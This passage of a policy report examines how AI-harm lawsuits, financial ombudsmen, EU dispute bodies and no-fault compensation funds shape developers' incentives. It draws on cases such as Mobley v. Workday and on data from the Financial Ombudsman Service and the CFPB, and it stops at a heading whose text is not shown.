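Changes that a court orders or a settlement requires are much easier to attribute to a lawsuit. SafeRent's settlement, for example, removed a score from its reports for five years. In August 2026 Meta agreed with state attorneys general to limit how minors use Instagram and Facebook (Wilkins, 2026, *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*). The Character.AI settlements may contain similar promises, but court documents disclose no terms, according to The Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). The company and the families' lawyers issued a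 joint statement praising the company's steps on teenage safety (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

### The coordinated cases and the states' suits

California courts now manage many of the suits against OpenAI together. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that Judge Stephen Murphy approved the coordination in early February 2026. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated suits at 33 by 1 December. Unlike a class action, coordination leaves each family with its own claim, but one judge can settle the questions they share. It should also spare OpenAI from producing the same records separately for each suit.

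The largest question the cases share is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If courts decide it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, which requires them to prove that the design was defective but not that OpenAI was careless. Otherwise, they can still sue for negligence, where the question is how a reasonable company would have behaved, and internal warnings would be even more important as evidence.

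The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, write that the main accusation is that the company made false claims of safety, especially to parents. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

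OpenAI cannot use its arbitration clause to keep states out of court, because states have not agreed to ChatGPT's terms. A state can also sue over a practice that affects everyone a little, without needing a bereaved family to hire a lawyer. State suits are therefore a better route than private ones for harms such as bad tax advice, which the complaints also mention.

So far the states have relied largely on information that was already public, from whistleblowers and from OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Disclosure in the lawsuits may later add more. But a developer whose safety report is quoted in nine complaints could decide to publish less next time, as some researchers think companies did after shareholders sued them.

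### When the harm passes through an employer

The chatbot companies built the product and dealt directly with its users. Derek Mobley's case tests what happens when another company stands between the developer and the person affected. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability.

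Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. American job discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in northern California, found that Workday was not an employment agency, since it does not find jobs for people. But she held that it could be an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had handed it their traditional job of rejecting candidates. By this reasoning, a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by a rule the employer typed in would not be an agent, while software that itself recommends some people and rejects others could be.

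Lin worried that otherwise, if an employer used a vendor's tool without knowing that it discriminated, an applicant could not show that the employer meant to discriminate and could not hold the vendor liable either.

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over who might want to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but they gave Workday a reason to find out, because it would face claims from applicants to many employers, while each employer sees only its own applicants.

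This matters for incentives because an employer can switch off a faulty tool but usually cannot repair it. If the court in *Mobley* had rejected the agent theory, Workday would have borne the cost only through its contracts and lost customers, as the unknown builder of Air Canada's chatbot may have. The theory depends on how much of the decision the customer has delegated, so a vendor could avoid it by giving employers a score and leaving the final decision to them, even if they always follow the score.

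### What changes in Europe on 9 December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. American judges still disagree about whether it is one. The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still apply to earlier ones. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, so a family could in principle sue the developer of a model inside another firm's app.

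An injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, though not fault. The directive makes each part easier for someone who cannot see inside the product:

1. The claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the conversations and a medical report.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets, and can require it in an understandable form.
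3. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned.
4. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court presumes it.

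The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumptions matter more in Europe than they would in the United States, because most European courts have never allowed the broad demands for documents that are routine in American lawsuits. Member states must also publish their appeal courts' final judgments in these cases online, where other developers can read them.

The directive covers death, physical injury, damage to property, loss of personal data files, and medically recognised psychological harm. A contract cannot exclude this liability. But information is not a product, so a developer may argue that a chatbot's words, rather than its software, caused the harm. Conway drew a similar distinction in Florida. The directive also does not compensate people for discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would not cover the claims over Moffatt's fare, Louis's flat or Mobley's jobs.

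The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to help with such cases. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and presumed that a company's breach of the EU's AI Act caused the harm. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, welcomed the idea but doubted it would work. It described a woman whose application is rejected by a biased screening tool. Even after she found out that software was involved and which company was to blame, she would have to ask for evidence without knowing what exists, get a court order, and pay an expert to interpret documents written for regulators.

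In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Several governments and much of the industry thought the AI Act and the revised product rules were enough, and the Commission was also cutting regulation to help European companies compete. Axel Voss, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the proposal, objected strongly to the withdrawal. Europeans with discrimination claims must now rely on national law, where they face most of the steps in Mozilla's example without the disclosure rules that would have shortened them.

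### Delay, secrecy and uneven access

Garcia's case settled after about 15 months, without a decision on whether the app was defective. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026) reports that the court dismissed the case once the parties agreed, leaving them 90 days to finalise terms or reopen it. AI products change faster than this. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of the California suits, in the same month that a judge coordinated the first of those suits, so any verdict will concern a model that ChatGPT no longer offers. A finding about its design could still apply to later models, but engineers would have to work out how much of it applies.

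Settlements often come just before a trial, when the public would learn the most. Patton (2026) reports in *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial* that YouTube reached a confidential settlement in June 2026, a month before a test case on social media harm was due to go to trial in Los Angeles. YouTube's rivals and other people with similar claims lost the chance to learn from the testimony. Families may have good reasons to accept a confidential settlement, including privacy and avoiding years in court, and a ban would cost some of them money. Publishing the alleged defect and any promised product change, but not the amount paid, would give other developers most of the information they need.

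The people who sue are also a poor sample of the people harmed. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon in April 2026, and Focal News reports that the family had no information from investigators for three months before they found lawyers in the United States. Their claim is the first from the Middle East in the California group. Two organisations, Tech Justice Law (2026) and the Social Media Victims Law Center, are involved in many of the suits and can take only a limited number of cases. Lawyers who work for a share of the damages will choose cases of death or severe injury with saved conversations. A developer that learned only from its lawsuits would learn a lot about suicidal teenagers but very little about people who lost a few hundred dollars to a wrong answer.

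### Products that become too cautious

Liability can also make a developer too cautious, because the developer pays for the harm but keeps only part of the benefit. Suppose a chatbot feature is worth $20 to each of 100,000 users, or $2 million in total, and causes $1.5 million of harm. The feature does more good than harm. But a developer that earns $10 per user makes only $1 million, so it will withdraw the feature if it has to pay for all the harm.

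A developer can also make the opposite mistake and keep a feature that does too much harm. If it expected to pay about 5% of the harm it caused, like the company in the earlier example, it would keep the feature even if the harm reached $15 million, because it would expect to pay only $750,000. This mistake is probably more common than overcaution for ordinary consumer losses, where few people claim. Overcaution is more likely after a child's death, when damages could be very large and the publicity is severe.

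Character.AI's cut-off for under-18s may be an example of this. The market research firm EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* called it a blanket approach, unlike that of platforms that limit time or filter content. It may still have been the right choice if the company could not reliably tell which teenagers were at risk. The lawsuits could not show whether it was, because they were brought by families whose children had been harmed, and teenagers who lost a harmless hobby had nothing to sue over.

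Free-speech advocates have a broader objection. FIRE, a civil liberties group, argues in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that Conway gave the constitutional issues only a cursory analysis. AEI, a think tank, sets out the company's argument that the court order Garcia wanted, changing how the chatbots work, would have limited what all other users could hear from them. That argument is weakest against remedies such as age checks, crisis messages and alerts to parents, which leave adults' conversations alone. It is stronger against a rule that would make a developer liable whenever a chatbot discusses death, because the easiest way to comply would be to refuse the subject to everyone, including people who are grieving. The settlement left both questions undecided, and Character.AI is unlikely to get an answer because it went bankrupt in October 2026, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup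 Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026).

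## Would an ombudsman or complaints body give developers better information?

An ombudsman's staff should learn about the false refund promises, wrong charges and unexplained refusals that seldom reach a lawyer. This knowledge helps a developer only if somebody passes it on, and the developer has a reason to act only if ignoring the problem costs it money. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, 25 years old, is a good case for checking both conditions.

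### How the Financial Ombudsman Service works

Parliament set up the service to settle disputes between financial firms and their customers quickly and with little formality. Consumers and small businesses can use it, but they must complain to the firm first, and the firm normally has eight weeks to reply. An investigator then looks at both sides' evidence and proposes an outcome. If either side disagrees, an ombudsman reviews the case and issues a final decision.

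That decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it, up to a limit on the award. A customer who rejects it can still sue, whereas an arbitrator's award under a clause like OpenAI's binds both sides.

The Financial Ombudsman Service received 214,872 new cases about 3,322 firms in the year to March 2026 (*Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026*, 2026). It found for the customer in 30% of the complaints it resolved, down from 34% the year before (*Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*). Excluding disputes over car loan commission, it resolved 77% of cases within six months.

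Of the new British cases, 158,417 concerned banking and consumer credit. In the early 2010s, the CFPB counted 411 consumer arbitrations a year in six financial markets in the United States, which has about five times as many people. The figures cover different products and years, and claims companies brought many of the British cases, but these differences are far too small to explain the gap. The gap suggests that a free service with no lawyers reaches people who would never file an arbitration.

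### What a complaint costs the firm

Every regulated firm pays the service an annual levy, which raised £72.2 million. The service also charges most firms £650 for each case after the first three in a year, whether they win or lose. Seven in ten of the firms that customers complained about paid no case fees.

Suppose a lender's AI system costs 1,000 customers £1,000 each, and 50 of them go to the ombudsman, who upholds 30% of the complaints. The lender pays £30,550 in fees on 47 cases and £15,000 in compensation. That is about £46 per harm, close to the $50 in the earlier court example, but two-thirds of it is fees. The lender can avoid the fees by refunding people who complain before they reach the ombudsman. Fixing the system saves more, but only if the fix costs less than £46 per harm avoided.

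The fee is also lower than the £1,174 that each case cost the service to resolve, so the levy, which careful firms pay too, covers much of the cost that a careless firm creates. Eight large groups, including Lloyds and Barclays, pay a sum fixed in advance based on their expected share of cases. The service adjusts it only if a group's actual volume is more than 5% above or below the forecast. Within that margin, an extra complaint doesn't raise the group's fee that year, although it may raise the next year's forecast.

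In August 2025 the service consulted on varying the fee by the stage a case reaches or by its outcome. Respondents widely supported charging by stage, which encourages firms to settle early. Charging more when the customer wins would give firms a stronger incentive to prevent harm, because the cost would fall mainly on those that had treated people badly.

### What firms have to do with complaints

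The Financial Ombudsman Service publishes ombudsmen's final decisions, naming the firm but not the customer. It also publishes complaint figures for each firm, but its latest set, which covers nine months, includes only firms with at least 45 complaints.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the firms, requires them to analyse complaints for common causes. A firm must consider whether the same cause affects its other products, and correct it where that is reasonable. The FCA also expects firms to consider customers who lost out but never complained. In March 2026 it published final guidance on identifying and rectifying harm, according to the law firm Freshfields' *FCA / FOS Reforms*. Tracing causes is important for harms that people cannot see. Mary Louis could not have detected a biased score from one rejection email, but a company that had to trace the cause of one complaint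 might find other people it had affected.

When a firm fails to learn from complaints, the ombudsman can report it to the FCA. The service made 18 formal referrals about such firms during the year, when more than 3,000 firms drew complaints. It also shares data informally, so it passes on more information than the referrals alone.

The service's own figures cannot show whether firms changed. New cases fell by 30%, but largely because the service began charging claims companies and the FCA announced plans for a compensation scheme for car-loan commission. Fraud complaints fell by 14%, partly because new rules led banks to reimburse more victims directly. However, at least some firms evidently wait for each customer to complain and win separately. The service began the year with 2,123 disputes over timeshare loans that were more than 12 months old, and it reports referring firms to regulators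 when they fail to learn from decisions it has already issued.

### Does publishing complaints change lenders?

American researchers have a better test in the CFPB, which has collected complaints about large banks since 2011. It confirms that the person is a customer, sends the complaint to the bank and asks for a reply within 15 days, but it does not check whether the complaint is true or order a remedy. On 28 March 2013 it published mortgage complaints online with the banks' names. At the time, its database held 81,680 complaints, over half of them about mortgages.

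Dou and Roh (2024), in *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*, asked whether borrowers then avoided the banks with the worst records. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because a bank with many complaints might have been losing customers anyway. Dou and Roh compared banks within a county and then compared counties, and they illustrate the method with two banks in Illinois:

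1. Wells Fargo had many complaints from Kendall County, and Bank of America had few. The difference between the changes in their applications there removes anything that affected the whole county, such as a fall in house prices.
2. Both banks had many complaints from McHenry County. The same difference there captures any general decline of Wells Fargo relative to Bank of America.
3. Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves the effect of Wells Fargo's worse published record in Kendall.

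Across all the banks and counties, a typical (one standard deviation) increase in published complaints reduced a bank's mortgage applications from a county by 10.5%. The drop first appeared in 2014. Total applications to the large banks did not fall, so borrowers seem to have moved from one to another. Small-business lending showed no such pattern, though it should have fallen too if a local slump were responsible. The banks' share prices also fell on average when the database opened, and fell further for banks with more complaints.

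The evidence on the banks' own conduct is weaker. A high monthly complaint rate tends to fall back towards the average by itself, so Dou and Roh measured how quickly this happened. Before publication, about 44 of every 100 excess complaints in one month carried over to the next. Afterwards, about 37 did, and the change came from the banks with the most complaints.

This test has no comparison group of banks whose complaints stayed private, so other changes after March 2013 could have contributed, such as new federal rules on how lenders manage mortgages, which took effect in January 2014. Dou and Roh found that the effect on applications faded in 2016 and 2017, and they think this is because banks had improved. Borrowers may also have stopped paying attention. Both explanations fit the data, but the faster fall in complaints makes improvement by banks somewhat more likely.

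Complaints can also give information to a company's competitors. *Learning from Peers*, by Dou and three colleagues, found that rival banks approved more mortgages and opened more branches in places where the large banks had drawn many complaints, according to the abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Study finds CFPB complaint database affects mortgage approval rates–of rival banks*. The effect was strongest for complaints about how banks decide whom to lend to.

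*Are the voices of customers louder when they are seen?*, a University of Maryland dissertation, found that banks with more published complaints also raised their mortgage approval rates relative to banks with fewer complaints in the same county. Li, of Boston College, found that racial gaps in mortgage lending narrowed after the CFPB began publishing customers' own accounts in June 2015. Higher approval rates don't necessarily show better conduct, because they would also rise if weaker applicants had gone elsewhere. A narrower racial gap is harder to explain that way.

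A public database of AI complaints would probably influence companies whose customers can easily switch, such as chatbot providers. In their study of mortgage complaints, Dou and Roh found larger effects in counties with more competition and more high school graduates, and smaller ones among non-white applicants. The database would do less for people who never chose the product. A tenant cannot avoid a landlord's scoring software by reading complaints about it, although the landlord might read them and choose different software. Complaint counts would also need to be adjusted for how widely each product is used, as Dou and Roh did by dividing complaints by the number of mortgages each bank had made. Otherwise, the most popular chatbot would tend to look the worst.

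### Europe's dispute bodies for online platforms

The EU has tried something closer to an ombudsman for technology companies. Under Article 21 of its Digital Services Act, users can take a platform's decision about a post or an account to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform must engage in good faith, but it does not have to accept the result.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, is free for users and covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Threads and Pinterest. It asks the platform for the disputed content and decides whether the platform followed its own policies. If the platform does not send the content within 30 days, the centre can issue a default decision in the user's favour. It received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were within its remit, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

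| What the user wanted | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Share overturned | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account restored | Over 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| A removed post restored | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Someone else's post taken down | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |

Overall, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 59% of the decisions it could review, but it could review only 28% of the cases it decided. Its earlier *Transparency Report* (2025) gave an overturn rate above three-quarters. According to Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*, that rate included cases where the platform had failed to cooperate, so it did not measure how often platforms made mistakes.

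The 59% doesn't measure the platforms' general error rate either. Three campaign groups supplied more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,900 cases that the centre reviewed, and they had reason to pick clear examples. The platforms' internal appeals, which the Act also requires, give a broader figure. Users contested 165 million decisions that way over two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*), or almost 50 million (European Commission, 2026, *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*). All the out-of-court bodies together examined only about 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of them (Stieffatre, Agence Europe). Nearly all the corrections therefore came from platforms' legally required reviews of their own decisions.

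The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in the three groups' cases, and it knows of only a handful that they carried out. In one case that involved AI directly, the media charity International Media Support complained in March 2026 about a TikTok video in which someone had put an artificial voice over a newsreader to make false claims about Russian missiles. The centre found that the video broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content, but it was still online in mid-April.

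A default decision helps the user even less. A platform that withholds the content from an Article 21 body loses the dispute but can leave the account suspended, whereas a company that withholds evidence under the EU's new product liability rules risks an enforceable court judgment. Dawn reported that YouTube sent no content during the centre's first ten months, so the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes. YouTube replied that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun sending content.

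The cases still produced useful information. digiQ, a Slovak group, complained about hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' automated filters had mostly missed or that nobody had assessed. Where the centre could review the posts, it agreed with digiQ 84% of the time. An engineer could learn that the filters were weak in Slovak, which a single complaint would not reveal. The centre told the European Commission and national regulators about the pattern for their report on systemic risks, so regulators may still hold a platform accountable for the pattern if it ignores the individual decisions.

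### Does company money buy leniency?

RTÉ (2025) reported that platforms pay the Appeals Centre a fee for each case. The centre's start-up grant came from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded. Despite this link, there is no sign that the centre gave Meta special treatment. In disputes over posts that platforms had left up, it overturned 71% of decisions by Instagram, which Meta owns, and 63% of TikTok's, though the mix of cases could explain the difference.

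Who chooses the decision-maker matters more. Research on securities disputes found that brokerage firms benefit when they help select arbitrators. Under the Digital Services Act, the user chooses among certified bodies and the platform pays the one chosen. A body that depends on case fees therefore has a reason to please users, and a platform could fairly object to that. Neither side can choose a rival to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and the levy gives it income that does not depend on any one firm's goodwill. An AI ombudsman with the same arrangement could avoid both biases.

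### What exists for AI

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets anyone who believes a company has broken the Act, whether or not they were harmed, complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products follow the rules. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but Article 85 gives the complainant no right to compensation or to a ruling on their case.

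Complaining to a market surveillance authority under the EU AI Act is almost the reverse of complaining to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The authority can demand a developer's technical documents and, for systems the Act classes as high-risk, its training data. Its staff could trace a recruitment tool's bias to its cause, which neither an ombudsman for employers nor the rejected applicant could easily do. But applicants have little reason to complain when they gain nothing personally, so the authority may receive few of the reports it needs to know where to look. A complaint must also allege a breach of the Act, whose heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, so a chatbot's wrong answer about an airline's refund policy would probably not qualify.

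Someone with a complaint may also struggle to find the right office. De Gregorio and Demková (2024), in *The Constitutional Right to an Effective Remedy in the Digital Age*, point out that the same problem with an algorithm can fall under the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and EU data protection law, each with its own procedures. They argue that adding remedies in this way has increased fragmentation and uncertainty, and that the authorities need to cooperate more closely.

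An ombudsman for AI remains a proposal. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggested in 2023 that the government consider one to support people affected by AI. A single office would spare people from working out which regulator is responsible. But it would need expertise in lending, housing, medicine and every other field where companies use AI, while existing ombudsmen already have expertise in their own fields.

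The nearest working example for a consumer is the online tribunal that decided Jake Moffatt's case. Moffatt paid C$125 in fees, which Air Canada had to repay. Unlike a decision under Article 21, the tribunal's order was binding and enforceable in court. The tribunal also published its reasons.

The tribunal decided one dispute on the evidence the two sides supplied. It had no duty to find out whether the chatbot had misled other passengers, or to report its findings to the chatbot's builder. An ombudsman's investigator could have asked Air Canada for similar conversations, and a rule like the FCA's would have required the airline to look for them. No public body could check whether the airline corrected the chatbot.

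### When complaints arrive in bulk

A free service attracts weak complaints as well as good ones. Professional representatives, who usually take a share of any compensation, brought half of the Financial Ombudsman Service's cases in 2024/25. Complainants withdrew or abandoned almost half of that year's 71,682 complaints about unaffordable lending, most of which came from representatives. In April 2025 the service began charging representatives £250 for each case beyond their first ten in a year, as City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul* describes. People who complained for themselves still paid nothing.

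Representatives' cases fell from 152,772 to 51,253 in a year, and the share of all cases that people withdrew or abandoned fell from 35% to 18%. If the charge had removed only weak complaints, the share the service upheld should have risen, other things being equal, but it fell from 34% to 30%. The mix of complaints also changed, so this does not prove that the charge deterred good claims, but the service can't yet rule that out. A charge on representatives also doesn't affect complaints that people write themselves with a chatbot.

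AI errors make the problem worse because one fault can affect thousands of people on the same day. If 10,000 customers of one firm each complained about a £100 loss, and each case cost £1,174, the service would spend nearly £12 million on losses of £1 million. The firm would owe about £6.5 million in fees, so it would probably refund everyone first. Mass complaints are a bigger problem when the firm disputes the principle behind them. The Financial Ombudsman Service ended the year with 157,990 unresolved cases, and it could not progress 92,956 of them, mostly about car-loan commission, until courts and the FCA had settled the underlying questions. Investigating complaints one at a time is a poor way to deal with a shared cause, and a bill now before Parliament would give the FCA more power to handle such events collectively.

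The same bill would narrow what the ombudsman can decide. At present, an ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances. The bill would treat a firm as having acted fairly if it met the relevant FCA rules as the FCA intended them. HM Treasury's *Financial Ombudsman Service reform to deliver fast and impartial complaint resolution* argues that the present approach creates uncertainty that holds back investment. The change makes sense in finance, which has detailed rules. An AI ombudsman with the same limit would be much weaker, because few rules yet cover what a chatbot should tell a customer. The ombudsman's decisions would be one way of working out those rules.

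The bill also requires the ombudsman and the FCA to publish joint reports on how the ombudsman decides different kinds of complaint. They plan to publish the first later in 2026, without waiting for the law to pass, according to TLT's *FOS confirms major overhaul of the complaints process* (2026). An engineer could find these reports more useful than thousands of separate decisions, if they describe causes as well as outcomes.

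### When the fault belongs to another company's model

The Financial Ombudsman Service has authority over financial firms, which usually doesn't include the companies that sell them AI models. Suppose 20 lenders use the same scoring tool, and each has five complaints about it in a year. No lender reaches the 45 complaints needed to appear in the published firm-by-firm figures. Each lender pays fees on two cases, for a total of £26,000 across all 20. The developer pays nothing and may not know that there were 100 complaints.

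An ombudsman could give developers better information if firms had to state which AI system and version contributed to a decision. It could then count complaints by system as well as by firm, and send each developer the pattern of complaints and a sample of cases with names removed. The cost would be modest because firms know whose software they bought. However, a firm may not know whether the model, its own settings or its staff caused an error, so the records would show which system was involved without establishing the cause.

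Payment is harder to arrange. An ombudsman could charge the developer the case fee when the model was at fault, but it would first have to establish fault, and it would need a legal right to the developer's records. EU market surveillance authorities already have such a right for high-risk systems. Lenders could also use their contracts to make developers reimburse fees and compensation for errors in their models. A large bank could probably insist on such a term, but a small lender with five complaints would have little bargaining power. Even with the term, the small lender would have to show that the model was to blame.

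## What would a compensation fund do to developers' incentives?

A compensation fund can pay injured people without deciding who was at fault, which an ombudsman would have to do before charging a developer. But a developer that has paid its share in advance may have little reason to prevent the next injury. Its incentive depends mostly on how the fund sets each company's contribution.

### The choices that define a fund

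The US Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has taken petitions since 1988. It covers vaccines that the federal government recommends for routine use in children or pregnant women. An injured person, or a parent, files a petition against the health secretary, not the manufacturer, and a court official called a special master decides it. A table lists injuries and time limits. If a child goes into anaphylactic shock within four hours of a listed vaccine, the law presumes the vaccine caused it. People with injuries outside the table have to prove causation with medical evidence. Nobody has to prove carelessness, and no manufacturer has to hand over documents or testify.

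The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Awards cover medical costs and lost earnings, but payments for pain and suffering are capped at $250,000. Congress set that cap in 1986, and inflation has since cut its value by about two-thirds.

Funds differ most in whether claimants keep the right to sue. People seeking compensation for vaccine injuries must go through the vaccine compensation programme first, but can then reject its award and sue, within limits. Families who applied to the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund gave up their right to sue the airlines, and 97% of the families of those killed took part. Most people seem willing to give up that right when payments are large and the outcome of a lawsuit is uncertain.

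| Scheme | What the claimant must show | Who pays | Can the claimant still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vaccine programme | A listed injury within a set time, or proof that the vaccine caused another one | Tax on each dose | After applying, on limited grounds |
| Workers' compensation, US states | That the injury arose from work | Employers, mostly through insurers | Not the employer, with rare exceptions |
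| Quebec car injuries, since 1978 | Bodily injury in a road accident | Drivers and vehicle owners | No |
| September 11th fund, 2001–2004 | Injury or death in the attacks | US government | No |

What a fund publishes is a separate choice. Special masters' decisions on vaccine claims are public, as are the totals for each vaccine. Workers' compensation files are usually confidential, even though insurers use them to set premiums.

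### One levy for two developers

Suppose two AI developers have the same number of users. Each year Developer A's product injures 100 people and Developer B's injures 1,000, and each injured person loses $1,000. Four in ten people in each group apply to a fund, which compensates them in full, paying $40,000 to A's users and $400,000 to B's. A flat levy would charge both developers the same amount, while experience rating would base each developer's contribution on its own record of harm.

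| How the fund sets the levy | A pays | B pays | B saves, per injury prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee per user, set in advance | $220,000 | $220,000 | $0 |
| Equal shares of whatever the fund pays out | $220,000 | $220,000 | $200 |
| Half equal share, half own record | $130,000 | $310,000 | $300 |
| Own record only | $40,000 | $400,000 | $400 |

Only the last column matters for prevention. The equal-share row makes the flat levy look better than it would with more developers, because only two share the savings. With 40 developers, B would keep $10 of every $400 the fund saved, so it wouldn't pay for a fix costing even $20 per injury prevented. Full experience rating would make a $200 fix worthwhile. The company in the earlier court example would have refused that fix because it expected to pay only $50 per harm.

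Experience rating still depends on injured people filing claims. If 5% applied instead of 40%, B would save $50 per injury, no more than in that court example.

A fully rated levy is also hard to run. One bad accident would make a small developer's record look terrible, and a new product has no record at all. Insurers deal with this by blending the two approaches, giving more weight to a company's own record as the company grows. The third row is a simple version of this. Any rated levy requires the fund to record which system caused each harm, and those records provide feedback that nobody has a reason to collect under a flat levy.

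### Vaccines: a flat levy and a protected industry

By mid-2025 people had filed more than 28,000 petitions with the vaccine programme. Special masters had decided about 25,000, and about 12,000 of those led to compensation, just under half. More than 5,000 of the unsuccessful petitions blamed vaccines for autism, a theory that special masters rejected in a series of test cases. Excluding those petitions, about 60% of decided cases led to compensation. The programme has paid out roughly $5 billion.

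The vaccine programme is slow, though. The law gives a special master 240 days to decide a petition, but the Government Accountability Office's *Vaccine Injury Compensation* (2014) found that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years. Negotiated settlements accounted for about 80% of the compensated claims since 2006. Engstrom's *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts* (2015) concluded that the programme had largely failed to deliver the speed and simplicity that Congress promised. Most arguments over AI harms would also be about causation, and removing the question of fault would not shorten them.

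Congress passed the 1986 vaccine compensation law mainly to keep manufacturers in business. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), families filed nine suits against makers of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. By then, two of the three American makers had left the market, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. The programme stabilised supply, and investment recovered. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) studied three federal policies that made vaccines more profitable, including the 1986 law, and found that clinical trials of new vaccines for the affected diseases rose about two and a half times.

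The effect on safety is much less certain. *Bruesewitz* held that families cannot sue a manufacturer for failing to choose a safer design. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that this would leave nobody to make sure that manufacturers kept up with scientific advances. In *Is "Delitigation" Associated with a Change in Product Safety?*, DeLong (2018) found more reported adverse events for vaccines licensed after the law than for older ones. But anyone can file such a report without showing that the vaccine caused the event, and doctors have become more used to reporting, so I would not put much weight on this finding.

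The tax does little to fill that gap. From 1988 to 1997 the rate for each vaccine depended on the injuries Congress expected it to cause, ranging from 6 cents a dose for the diphtheria and tetanus vaccine to $4.56 for the one that also covered whooping cough. Congress then replaced these rates with the flat 75 cents. Even the old rates depended on the type of vaccine, not the manufacturer, so a company with a safer version of a vaccine paid as much as its rivals.

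The programme has been better at producing information. Atanasoff, Ryan and colleagues (2010), in *Shoulder Injury Related to Vaccine Administration*, described 13 patients with lasting shoulder damage, drawn from the programme's own claims, and suggested that the needle had gone in too high. The government later added the injury to the table, and it became one of the most common grounds for a petition. The person giving the injection is at fault, but the tax falls on the vaccine. An AI fund that charged only developers would likewise charge the wrong party whenever the harm came from a deployer setting the system up badly.

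### Workers' compensation and deaths at work

Workers' compensation is closer to experience rating. American states began adopting it in the 1910s, and injured workers gave up the right to sue their employers in return for benefits that didn't require proof of fault. Large employers' premiums depend heavily on their own claims, while small employers pay close to the average for their industry.

Moore and Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation*, estimated that without this no-fault system the rate of deaths at work would be between a fifth and a third higher. But Fishback (1987), in *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace*, found that deaths in coal mining rose by roughly a fifth when states switched from lawsuits to workers' compensation. Miners worked underground with little supervision, so the owners may have found it cheaper to pay for accidents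 than to prevent them, and miners who knew they would be compensated may have taken more risks. An AI developer can supervise its product far more closely than a mine owner could supervise miners.

*Systematic Review of the Prevention Incentives of Insurance and Regulatory Mechanisms for Occupational Health and Safety* (Tompa, Trevithick and McLeod, 2007) found moderate evidence that experience rating reduces injuries. Some of the apparent reduction may come from injuries going unreported. In *Funding Fairness* (2012), a review of Ontario's scheme, Harry Arthurs concluded that experience rating had almost certainly led some employers to suppress claims. A developer with an experience-rated levy would have the same incentive. It might, for instance, offer users small refunds in return for not applying to the fund, so the fund would need its own way of learning about injuries.

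### Do more people die on the road under no-fault insurance?

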